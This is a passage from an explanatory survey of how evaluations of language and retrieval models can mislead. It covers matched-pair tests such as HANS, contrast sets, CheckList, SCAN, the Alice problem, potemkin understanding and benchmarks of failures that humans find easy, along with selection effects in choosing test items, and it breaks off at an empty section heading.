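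S and colleagues designed Atomic LIMIT to test whether wording caused the errors. Some likes in the original LIMIT share a word, such as "iced tea" and "black tea", and the models split many of them into several tokens. Atomic LIMIT uses single-token nouns with dissimilar meanings. Without extra training, the multi-vector model's recall@2 rose from 27% to 97%, while the single-vector model's recall@10 rose only from 1% to 3%. Wording therefore explains most of the multi-vector model's errors but very few of the single-vector model's.

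### Competition from irrelevant documents

Another explanation is that the relevant documents are lost among the irrelevant ones. Promptriever's recall@2 is 54.3% on the small version and 3.0% on the full one. The queries and their answers are the same in both, so the drop must come from the 49,954 extra documents.

S and colleagues found that a query's scores for irrelevant documents roughly follow a bell curve. If a relevant document scores three standard deviations above the average irrelevant one, each irrelevant document has about a 0.13% chance of scoring higher. Among 46 documents this will hardly ever happen, but among 50,000 about 67 irrelevant documents will rank above the relevant one.

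Dimension still matters in this account because longer vectors make the scores less noisy. In S and colleagues' simplified model of single vectors, the chance of an irrelevant document outranking a relevant one falls exponentially with the dimension *d* divided by the document's length. For multi-vector models, the divisor is only the logarithm of the length.

But noise of this kind doesn't explain scores as low as those on LIMIT. Suppose each like had a random direction and a document's vector were the sum of its 48 likes, scaled to length one. With 1,024 dimensions, a relevant document would on average score about 4.6 standard deviations above the irrelevant ones, and a document with that score would usually outscore every irrelevant document in a collection of 50,000. The trained models do much worse than these random vectors would. Crowding also can't explain why the best single-vector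 model scores only 54.3% on the small version.

### Good query vectors that models do not find

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested document vectors separately from the query encoder. They kept an existing model's document vectors and, for each query, used an optimiser to search for any query vector that would rank the relevant documents first. On LIMIT, the search succeeded for every query, even with document vectors from DistilBERT, a small, older model with 768 dimensions. They did not require a minimum margin, so some of these query vectors may leave little room for error.

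After training on 700 of the queries, a larger Qwen3 embedding model got all 700 right but had a recall@2 of only 6.8% on the other 300. Picking two of the 46 documents at random would give 4.3%, so the model had learned almost nothing that carried over to new queries. A multi-vector model trained on the same queries scored 99.8% on the other 300.

The same problem appears on more realistic tasks. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching questions to documents requires reasoning, suitable query vectors existed for over 95% of the relevant documents in nearly every category. After training, Qwen3's average recall was 98% on the training queries and 25% on new ones. The multi-vector model averaged only about 18% on new ones, so it is not a general remedy despite its success on LIMIT. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that a better training method might narrow the gap.

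They also proved that learning to produce query vectors can be extremely hard even when a small network could do it perfectly. In their artificial task, the right documents depend on the parity of hidden groups of keywords. Any method that learns only from averages over the training data needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the vocabulary. The multi-vector model learned LIMIT easily, so LIMIT is not a task of this kind. The proof shows what can happen in principle but does not explain the LIMIT scores.

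### What the theorem still explains

None of these papers refutes the margin theorem, and both S and colleagues and Wikum and colleagues confirmed that single-vector models do very badly on LIMIT. The weak point is the claim that the theorem explains these results. Weller and colleagues come close to conceding this in the ICLR version of their paper, where they say that failure on a task that fits into 12 dimensions suggests "other architectural weaknesses". The failure therefore looks less like a structural limit than like transformers' trouble with parity, where a solution exists but training seldom finds it.

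The theorem matters more when each query has many relevant documents. Of the 20 datasets that Wikum and colleagues examined, TREC-COVID was the clear exception to their finding that good query vectors exist. Its queries have about 500 relevant documents each, and the best query vectors the optimiser found had an average recall of 49% with DistilBERT's 768 dimensions and 74% with Qwen3's 2,560. Geometry may be limiting recall there, though different document vectors might raise it.

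A clearer test would be to train models that differ only in *d*, keep the number of irrelevant documents fixed, and see whether the point of failure moves with *d*, as it does with state size in the copying task. For now, a developer who blames the LIMIT scores on too few dimensions would probably gain little from longer vectors. Using all 4,096 of Qwen3's dimensions instead of the first 1,024 raised its recall@2 on the small version of LIMIT from 17.8% to 19.0%.

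## Changing test items to catch shortcuts

Many shortcuts come from regularities in the training data, so theorems about the architecture won't predict them. An evaluator can still look for one by writing down the rule the test should measure and a shortcut that gives the same answers on most of the usual items. The evaluator then finds inputs on which the two disagree and uses them to build matched pairs, in which a small change to an item changes the right answer but not the shortcut's answer. Photographs of one scene with and without a tank would make such a pair. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both items correctly.

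### Two rules that usually agree

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts in natural language inference. In this task, a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Researchers commonly trained models for this task on MNLI, a dataset with 392,702 training examples.

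Whether a premise entails a hypothesis depends on what the sentences mean, but a model could use a much simpler rule and answer yes whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Among the MNLI training examples where this rule applies, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 where it was right and 261 where it was wrong. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contained a negation, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle those by adding another simple rule about negation, so training put little pressure on it to drop the first one.

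The word-overlap rule and the intended rule disagree about the second of these items:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Word-overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | yes | yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | no | yes |

The premises contain exactly the same words and the hypotheses are identical, so vocabulary, length and topic can't explain a difference in the model's answers. The upper item is the control, because a model that got it wrong too might simply have trouble with passive sentences.

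McCoy and colleagues also tested two narrower rules. A model following the first accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, so it wrongly concludes from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. A model following the second accepts any complete clause from the premise, so it wrongly concludes from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. Their test set, HANS, has 30 templates with 1,000 items each, and the hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the items. They chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of each verb. Otherwise a model could have rejected a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" as absurd without checking whether it followed from the premise.

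### Scoring each pair as a unit

A model that guesses between two answers gets 50% of items right but only 25% of pairs, because it has to guess correctly twice. If the two items in each pair have different answers, a model that always gives the same answer also gets 50% of items right, but no pairs.

| What the model does | Items right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
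| Always gives the same answer | 50% | 0% |
| Knows half the pairs and gives one fixed answer to the rest | 75% | 50% |
| Gets a random quarter of the items wrong | 75% | 56% |
| Gets both halves wrong in a quarter of the pairs and all the rest right | 75% | 75% |

In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) worked out the minimum and maximum number of pairs a model can get fully right at a given accuracy. If a model answers *a* items correctly across *n* pairs, it must get at least *a* − *n* pairs fully right and can get at most *a*/2. With 150 correct items across 100 pairs, the 50 errors can fall in as few as 25 pairs or as many as 50, so the model gets between 50 and 75 pairs fully right.

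An evaluator should therefore report both the item score (the share of items answered correctly) and the pair score (the share of pairs in which both items are answered correctly). If errors fall at random, the pair score is about the square of the item score. A pair score well below that means the model often gets exactly one item in a pair right, as it would if it ignored the change between them.

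The chance level also depends on how many items are in each set. Guessing between two answers gets all four items in a set right only about 6% of the time, so evaluators can't compare scores between tests with sets of different sizes.

### What HANS found

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The ranges below cover the three rules.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, correct answer yes | HANS, correct answer no |
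|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (a transformer) | 84% | 95–99% | 4–16% |
| ESIM (recurrent) | 77% | 98–100% | 1–2% |
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1–3% |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67% | 93–96% | 2–11% |

BERT averages about 55% on all of HANS, slightly above the score expected from guessing, but splitting the results by correct answer shows that it nearly always answered yes. McCoy and colleagues did not score pairs, but the pair score for passive sentences like those about the judge can be calculated from their results. BERT got 100% of these items right when the answer was yes and 0% when it was no, so its pair score is zero however the items are paired.

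Adding 30,000 examples in the style of HANS to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 100% for all three rules and both answers, while its MNLI score only rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. The ordinary held-out test barely distinguished a model that relied on the shortcut from one that had dropped it.

The same training helped Decomposable Attention much less, because its structure ignores word order. Its accuracy reached only 26% on the word-overlap items whose answer is no. BERT's failure came from its training data instead. No one could have told the two causes apart from the scores before retraining, which were almost equally bad.

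Retraining could also replace one shortcut with another. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues left passive examples whose answer was "yes" out of the retraining data but kept those whose answer was "no". BERT's accuracy on the passive "yes" items then fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails anything. Someone who tested only the items that BERT used to get wrong would have missed the drop.

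### Tests for shortcuts that nobody has named

HANS tests whether models use particular rules, but a model might use one that nobody thought of. Around the same time, other researchers developed test designs that require less advance knowledge of the shortcut.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that a benchmark's makers edit some of its test items by hand, usually to change the right answer. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set. The edits are small, so most of the misleading cues stay in place, including any that the editor hasn't noticed. The editors work without seeing a model's answers, because otherwise their edits would tend to reflect that one model's quirks.

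Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. A BERT model's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and the model got every item right in 77.8% of the contrast sets. On DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a passage, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. For most of the datasets, writing 1,000 edited items took about a week of work.

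Their most informative result concerns a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, that phrase belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard test of parsing, but it got both versions right in only 17.3% of the sets. Choosing at random between the two words would give 25%. The parser seems to have preferred one attachment for each combination of words, regardless of what came next.

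Comparing pair scores with item scores supports this explanation. Johnson and Marasović put the parser's average item score at 55.3%, so random errors would have given a pair score of about 31%. A reading-comprehension model had a pair score of 17.6%, almost the same as the parser's, but its item score was only 40.1%, so random errors would have given about 16%. The parser scored higher on single items, but it was the one that ignored the edits.

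In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method based on ideas from software testing. It starts with a list of abilities, such as handling negation, typos or the order of events. For each ability, the evaluator writes up to three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test consists of simple items with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer only in one direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a customer's message should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

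Templates make it easy to produce many test items. One template combined a negation, a positive verb and a noun to give sentences like "I didn't love the food". Google's commercial service for detecting positive or negative sentiment failed on 76.4% of them. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the time.

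BERT failed on 84.8% of the same sentences, although it got 91.5% of the items containing a negation right in its usual benchmark. Scoring those items separately would not have revealed the problem, because the model could apparently get most of them right without handling the kinds of negation that CheckList tested.

An evaluator can run invariance tests on any text without knowing the right answer. But a model that gives every input the same answer passes all of them, so evaluators also need tests in which the answer should change.

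CheckList also helps people think of tests. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Those without help found an average of 2.2 significant bugs, those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. With only six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 is weak evidence that the templates helped.

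### Holding out combinations of known parts

An evaluator can also leave the items alone and change which ones the model trains on. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) did this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A model has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump, and "jump thrice" becomes three jumps.

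When Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best one got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on 4% of the commands was enough for about 93% accuracy. They then trained the networks on every command that needs at most 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 to 48. The words and their meanings were the same, but the best accuracy was 20.8%.

One possible explanation is that the networks stopped too early. Lake and Baroni tested this by giving the networks the correct length of each answer. The score of the network that did best on this test rose to 60.2%, but the network with the best overall results only improved from 13.8% to 23.6%. Stopping early was therefore part of the problem, to a degree that varied by network.

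Length makes this split hard to interpret, because a longer answer offers more chances for error. Another of their splits avoids this problem. Its training data includes "jump" only on its own but other verbs in all kinds of combinations, and its test contains combinations with "jump". The networks did very poorly on this too, as *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts. However, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni's own group later criticised the original splits and designed new ones, on which networks still failed to combine familiar words correctly.

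The four designs detect different things:

| Design | What a failure can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | The model follows a particular cheap rule | Rules that nobody named |
| Contrast sets | The model's answer doesn't follow a change in meaning | Abilities that the original test never needed |
| CheckList | The model lacks a listed ability, even one that is rare in the benchmark | Abilities missing from the list |
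| SCAN | The model can't recombine parts it has learned | Shortcuts that also work on the new combinations |

Failures that fit none of these designs usually come to light only when someone runs into them and collects them.

### One problem with different numbers

Developers train large language models on much of the public internet, so evaluators can rarely control what is in a model's training data. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, therefore used a problem so easy that changing the numbers shouldn't matter. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

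Each model answered the question with four different choices of numbers, at least 30 times for each choice and type of prompt. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one choice and almost never with another. The pattern was similar with all three types of prompt, including one that told the model to think carefully and one that allowed only the final answer. Averaged over the four choices, GPT-4o got 58.9% right, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%. All the other conventional language models scored below 40%.

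The control problems begin like the original problem but end with a different question. One asks how many brothers Alice's sister has, which is *N*. Another asks how many siblings Alice has. A third asks how many girls there are in total, which is *M* + 1, the same answer as in the original. The models did well on all three, including models that almost always failed the original, so they could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl.

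The controls are also easier than the original, as Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge, because none of them requires the model to see the family from the brother's position. They rule out problems with reading and arithmetic, but they don't prove that the models had the other abilities the problem requires. The variation in results between choices of numbers is better evidence, since all four versions require the same reasoning and are equally easy for a person.

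Other results suggest that some good scores came from leaked test questions. Nezhurina and colleagues released the Alice problem in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out the next month. It solved the original almost perfectly, even with Bob in place of Alice, but did badly on a new version that included both Alice and Bob. The researchers reproduced this pattern by training a small Llama model on problems made from the original template. Its accuracy rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100% on most versions of the original, but it still failed the new one. Leaked questions could therefore explain Claude's scores, but the experiment doesn't establish that they were the cause.

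Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did better but still varied a lot. The table compares their scores on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, with those on a version of the Alice problem about friends instead of siblings.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |
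| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |

OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did best, with averages above 70% across three versions of the problem and only small differences between choices of numbers.

Nezhurina and colleagues list the lack of variety in their problems as a key limitation. Asking GPT-4 the same four questions hundreds of times measures its success on those questions very precisely, but four questions are a small sample. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) uses the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for testing one way of posing a task and drawing a conclusion about the task in general. This is a reason not to treat 48% as GPT-4's success rate on simple family problems. It doesn't affect the finding that irrelevant changes can take the model from near-certain success to near-certain failure, because one clear example is enough to show that.

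The effect also doesn't appear in every set of simple problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues had earlier built a test called GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K questions into templates in the same way. According to Nezhurina and colleagues, the GSM-Symbolic results don't conclusively show that strong models break down on simple problems, and suggest that GPT-4o handles them well.

### Defining a concept and using it

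Evaluators can also match items by the concept they require instead of by their wording. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) start with why exams work for people. People misunderstand haikus in only a few common ways, so someone who can define a haiku correctly can almost certainly recognise one too. The researchers use the term "keystone" for a question or set of questions, such as asking for a definition, that people get right only if they understand the concept. If a model passes the keystone but gets the concept wrong elsewhere, they say it has potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

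"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the model had to say whether given examples fitted the concept, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates for the first of these tasks, so that a model guessing between yes and no would score 1. GPT-4o's published rate of 0.53 therefore means it was wrong about 27% of the time. The table gives ordinary error rates for all three tasks.

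| Model | Recognising | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme. It then had to complete a third line to rhyme with "out", and chose "soft". When asked directly, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. The direct question works as a control item, and makes the example much more convincing than the wrong rhyme alone, which poor knowledge of how words sound could explain.

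The models also gave inconsistent answers. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its output was an example. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in about 32% of cases and o3-mini's in about 1%. This suggests that some models had no stable representation of the concept, rather than a stable but wrong one.

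The weakest part of the study is its comparison with people. The argument depends on the claim that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not report scores for people on the same tasks. Instead, they judged that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes. That is plausible for the rhyme, but less obvious for constructing a game in which only certain players have a dominant strategy. Some students who know the definition of a dominant strategy would probably get that task wrong.

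Another objection is that a single definition is too weak a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues raised this themselves and ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify up to four examples correctly to pass. They then checked whether models that passed could classify ten more correctly in a row. The share that did rose from 19% with a definition alone to 40% with four examples added. They call this gain modest, but the standard is strict, since a model with an 85% chance of getting each example right would get ten in a row only about 20% of the time.

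### When the altered item is harder

The main weakness of all these methods is that changing an item can make it harder, ambiguous or unnatural, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. HANS contains sentences such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which many readers would misread without a comma after "presented". Crowd workers got 76% of HANS items right, compared with 92% for MNLI in an earlier study, even though McCoy and colleagues had excluded more than half of the HANS participants for failing very simple check questions. Three people with training in linguistics got 97% of HANS items right.

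HANS was therefore harder than the ordinary test, but difficulty alone can't explain the models' results. The crowd workers were about equally accurate when the answer was yes (75%) and when it was no (77%), while BERT was almost always right when the answer was yes and almost always wrong when it was no. Comparing only overall scores would have hidden this difference between the people's errors and the model's.

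Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their ten datasets, making sure that nobody answered items they had written. The drops for people and models were:

| Dataset | Drop for the model | Drop for people |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 9.6 points | 0.4 points |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for and against claims) | 4.6 points | 1.2 points |
| ROPES (cause and effect in a passage) | 15.2 points | 3.0 points |
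| Quoref (who or what a phrase refers to) | 15.1 points | 6.8 points |

The edits hardly affected people's performance on film reviews, so the model's drop there is good evidence of a shortcut. On Quoref, nearly half of the model's drop could come from the edited items being harder. The other six datasets, including DROP, where the model's score fell furthest, have no such comparison with human performance.

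The choice of items to edit can also skew results. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) reports that the DROP questions behind the contrast sets were notably harder than the test as a whole even before they were edited. Comparing scores on the edited items with scores on the full test would therefore exaggerate the effect of the edits. Comparing each edited item with its own original avoids this problem.

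When a language model edits the test items, they may become too easy to expose shortcuts. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) found that models often scored higher on contrast sets written by GPT-4o than on the original test.

Test items also need wording that rules out unintended readings. In the Alice problem, the answer of *M* + 1 assumes that all the children have the same parents, and a strict reader could object that Alice's brother might have a half-sister. Nezhurina and colleagues added a sentence to the version about friends to rule out other readings. Test writers also need to choose numbers for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. If Alice had three brothers and two sisters, a model that repeated the number of brothers would give the right answer, 3, by accident.

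As a further safeguard, the evaluator can make an edit of the same size that doesn't change the answer. In the example from HANS, the evaluator could replace "judge" with "lawyer" in both the premise and the hypothesis. If the model also fails on these items, the editing itself is probably causing the failures. If it fails only when the answer changes, a shortcut is the more likely cause.

### How newer models do

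Newer models do much better on the shortcuts that HANS tested, but not on all of them equally. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) reports that, on items where the right answer is "no", GPT-4 scored 92% to 94% for the word-overlap rule, where BERT had scored 16%. For the rules about runs of words and clauses, GPT-4 scored only 35% to 49% on these items. It scored at least 96% on the matching "yes" items, so it still leaned towards answering "yes".

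*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested whether models judge syllogisms by logic or by believability, scoring each answer against both. The two standards can disagree because a valid syllogism can have an unbelievable conclusion, and an invalid one can have a believable conclusion. On average, the models' answers matched logic 81.7% of the time and believability 56.2% of the time. Six models scored above 95% on logic, while two small Llama models matched believability more often than logic.

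Simple CheckList-style changes still caused errors in 2025. In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly classified the sentiment of 86% to 94% of the original texts. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the tests on altered texts, and Gemini passed 74% to 90%. These failures are far milder than the commercial services' near-total failures in 2020.

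SCAN's length split has remained harder for models. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on SCAN for a purpose-built architecture, but ordinary transformers trained on SCAN still failed on longer sequences. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, beat ordinary training on this split, but accuracy still fell with both methods as the answers got longer.

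*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all the nouns from inference items instead of changing them. Without the nouns, a model that relied on the full meaning of the sentences should fall most of the way to chance accuracy. On MNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, 43%. Some items can still be answered without their nouns, so not all of this remaining accuracy comes from shortcuts or memorised items. On ANLI, a harder inference dataset, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept only about a quarter, while Grok 4.7 kept 38%.

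The drops have therefore shrunk most on the older, named shortcuts, but how much of the improvement is general is unclear. HANS has been public since 2019 and the original Alice problem since 2024, so later models may have trained on both. The newest closed model in the Alice study, o3-mini, dates from early 2025, well before the leading systems of late 2026. To find out whether those systems have stopped using a shortcut, an evaluator would need to write new templates for the same pair of rules and keep them private until after the test.

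## Collecting tasks that people find easy and models fail

Someone has to suspect a shortcut before using HANS, and list the abilities to test before using CheckList. Neither method would have led anyone to ask how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them, a question that models from several companies get wrong. Evaluators find failures like this by collecting tasks that people do easily and testing models on them. They can ask people for examples, write variants of known errors, or borrow tests that psychologists developed for people. Choosing questions because a model got them wrong makes that model look worse than it is.

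### Asking students for failures

For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected questions from students in a graduate AI course at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Each student proposed five questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots of October 2025 got wrong. The researchers clarified ambiguous wording and cut the set from about 287 questions to 235 by removing duplicates and questions that were too hard for people or too easy for models. About 46% of the remaining questions use only text, 36% ask the model to draw something, and 18% ask about an image.

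Each question has a reference solution that gives the expected answer, the conditions a correct answer must meet and some likely mistakes. The language model Gemini 3 Flash compared every response with this solution and marked it right or wrong. On a sample of more than 100 responses, its marks agreed with human judgments 96.6% of the time for text and 90.9% for drawings. The two best image generators scored 54.8% and 53.6%, a difference much smaller than the grader's error rate.

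Santelmo and colleagues tested 38 models, including these:

| Model | Text questions | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 73.8% | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 71.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 36.0% |

They also sorted the questions into 12 types in three groups: tasks about objects, abstract reasoning, and language and knowledge. Spatial reasoning was the most common type, but that partly reflects what the students thought of trying. No model scored above 57% on counting objects in images. The best score on recognising attributes and patterns was 42%, but this type had only six questions, so each was worth about 17 points. Because a type can have so few questions, a larger model doing worse on one type than a smaller model from the same family is weak evidence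 of a real difference.

Letting models run code had mixed effects on the text questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved by 9 points, but GPT-5.4 lost 5. Santelmo and colleagues read the failed attempts and found that models often wrote correct code and then miscopied the text it was supposed to process.

### Writing variants of known errors

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with elementary mistakes by newly released models that people had posted on social media. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 questions and sorted the skills involved into 23 narrow abilities. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each meant to test one ability.

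A seed question had to draw at least one wrong answer when five models tried it four times each. It also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise and absurd for a leading model to get wrong, a criterion named "Shock Value". The researchers found 321 such seeds. The final exam has 136 families of four questions, covering 20 of the abilities. Each family consists of a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

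Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On a stricter score, a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers all four correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. If its errors had been spread randomly, it would have failed about 30% of the families instead of 7.6%, so the errors must be concentrated in a few families. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on families, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

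Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% to miscounted objects. Since 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image, a majority of visual errors would be unsurprising even if the models handled images as well as text. But the error rate on questions with images was still at least about twice the rate on the others. Giving the models more time to reason also helped far less with images than with text, which suggests that carelessness was not the main problem.

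### Borrowing tests from clinical psychology

Neuropsychologists have long used sets of simple visual tasks to find out which parts of a patient's vision are impaired. In 2024, researchers at the University of Auckland gave 51 such tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Twenty-nine of the tests came from clinical batteries and 22 from a toolbox based on experimental psychology, and together they used 1,586 images.

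The researchers compared each score with the average for healthy adults. Published averages existed for 24 tests, and the rest came from 60 people recruited online. Clinicians usually count a patient as impaired on a test if the score is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude were each impaired on 18 of the 50 tests that had the necessary data, and Gemini on 16. If healthy people's scores follow a bell curve, a typical healthy adult would score that low on about one of the 50.

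Some of these impairments may be small. If nearly everyone gets full marks on a test, the cutoff for impairment is just below full marks, and a model can fall below it with a few mistakes.

The models did much worse than people on low-level tests, which ask for comparisons of length, size or orientation, and on mid-level tests, which require grouping fragments into a shape or seeing a partly hidden figure. They did slightly better than people on high-level tests, such as naming objects from outlines. The models named separate letters and shapes as well as people did, but their accuracy dropped considerably when the same figures overlapped, which makes the test with separate figures close to a control item.

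All three models had similar strengths and weaknesses, so the pattern was not a quirk of one company's training. But the format of the tests could explain part of it. Most of the tests that asked the models to name something were high-level, and models trained on captioned images are likely to be good at naming. Some of the clinical tests also had only five trials.

A borrowed test battery has a great advantage: its tasks were chosen before these models existed, so nobody could have picked them because the models failed. But it may miss failures that no human patient has. The scores are also out of date, though basic vision is still a weak point. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which covers 21 visual abilities, GPT-6 Astra led outright in 11 but did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour.

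### How chance errors become an apparent weakness

Suppose two models, A and B, each have an 80% chance of getting any question right. They take a test with ten questions on each of ten topics. A simulation can use the decimals of π as random digits, where a 0 or a 1 counts as a wrong answer. Decimals 1 to 100 give A's results, decimals 201 to 300 give B's, and decimals 101 to 200 give A's results when it then answers a new variant of every question.

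| | All 100 questions | The 16 that A first missed |
|---|---|---|
| A, original questions | 84% | 0% |
| B, original questions | 83% | 81% |
| A, fresh variants | 77% | 69% |

An evaluator who kept only the 16 questions that A missed would report that B beat A by 81% to 0%, although the two are equally able. The fresh variants remove most of this false gap, because A answers 11 of the 16 correctly. The rest is chance, since an 80% success rate would give about 13 correct answers on average. If A had lacked an ability that the 16 questions required, it would have failed the variants too.

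Sorting results by topic also creates false weaknesses. B missed five of the ten questions on the fifth topic through bad luck, but the result looks like a serious problem. This happens more often when the groups are smaller and when there are more of them.

The student questions show signs of the same effect. GPT-5 was available in October 2025, yet it later answered 70.6% of the text questions correctly, and 82.4% correctly at least once in four tries. Many of the questions therefore did not make it fail every time. The students may also have used weaker settings than Santelmo and colleagues, who tested the models with reasoning switched on.

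Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the text questions. Santelmo and colleagues take such gains as evidence that newer models are significantly more robust. But they say the students wrote the questions mainly to challenge two leading models. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of those two, some of the improvement comes from choosing questions it had failed.

The filter for *Humanity's First Exam* could admit questions that models rarely get wrong. Each seed got 20 tries and needed only one error, so a question that every model answers correctly 97% of the time would still have a 46% chance of producing one. The three variants guard against this, because a slip on the seed is unlikely to recur on all of them. Kelly and colleagues also chose seeds using older models than the top scorers, so the leaders' scores don't include the errors that got the questions selected. But the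 older models came from the same three companies as the leaders, and newer models may inherit some of their weaknesses, so a model from a fourth company could score misleadingly well by comparison.

Evaluators can score the seeds and the variants separately. If a model does worse on the seeds than on variants of equal difficulty, the difference is an estimate of the selection effect.

Selection is strongest when a benchmark keeps only questions that every tested model fails. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried each candidate question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. The University of Sydney (2026) says this is why the first scores were so much lower than on other benchmarks. Because these models were used to filter the questions, their low scores were partly built in and are a poor measure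 of how far they were behind experts.

Failures that many models share are harder to explain by chance. In *HumanSightBench*, eight models each tried every item three times, and all 24 attempts failed on 461 of the 2,876 items. If each attempt had even a 50% chance of success, all 24 would fail on a given item only about once in 17 million cases. But all the models would also fail an item if its answer key were wrong.

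### What a human baseline corrects

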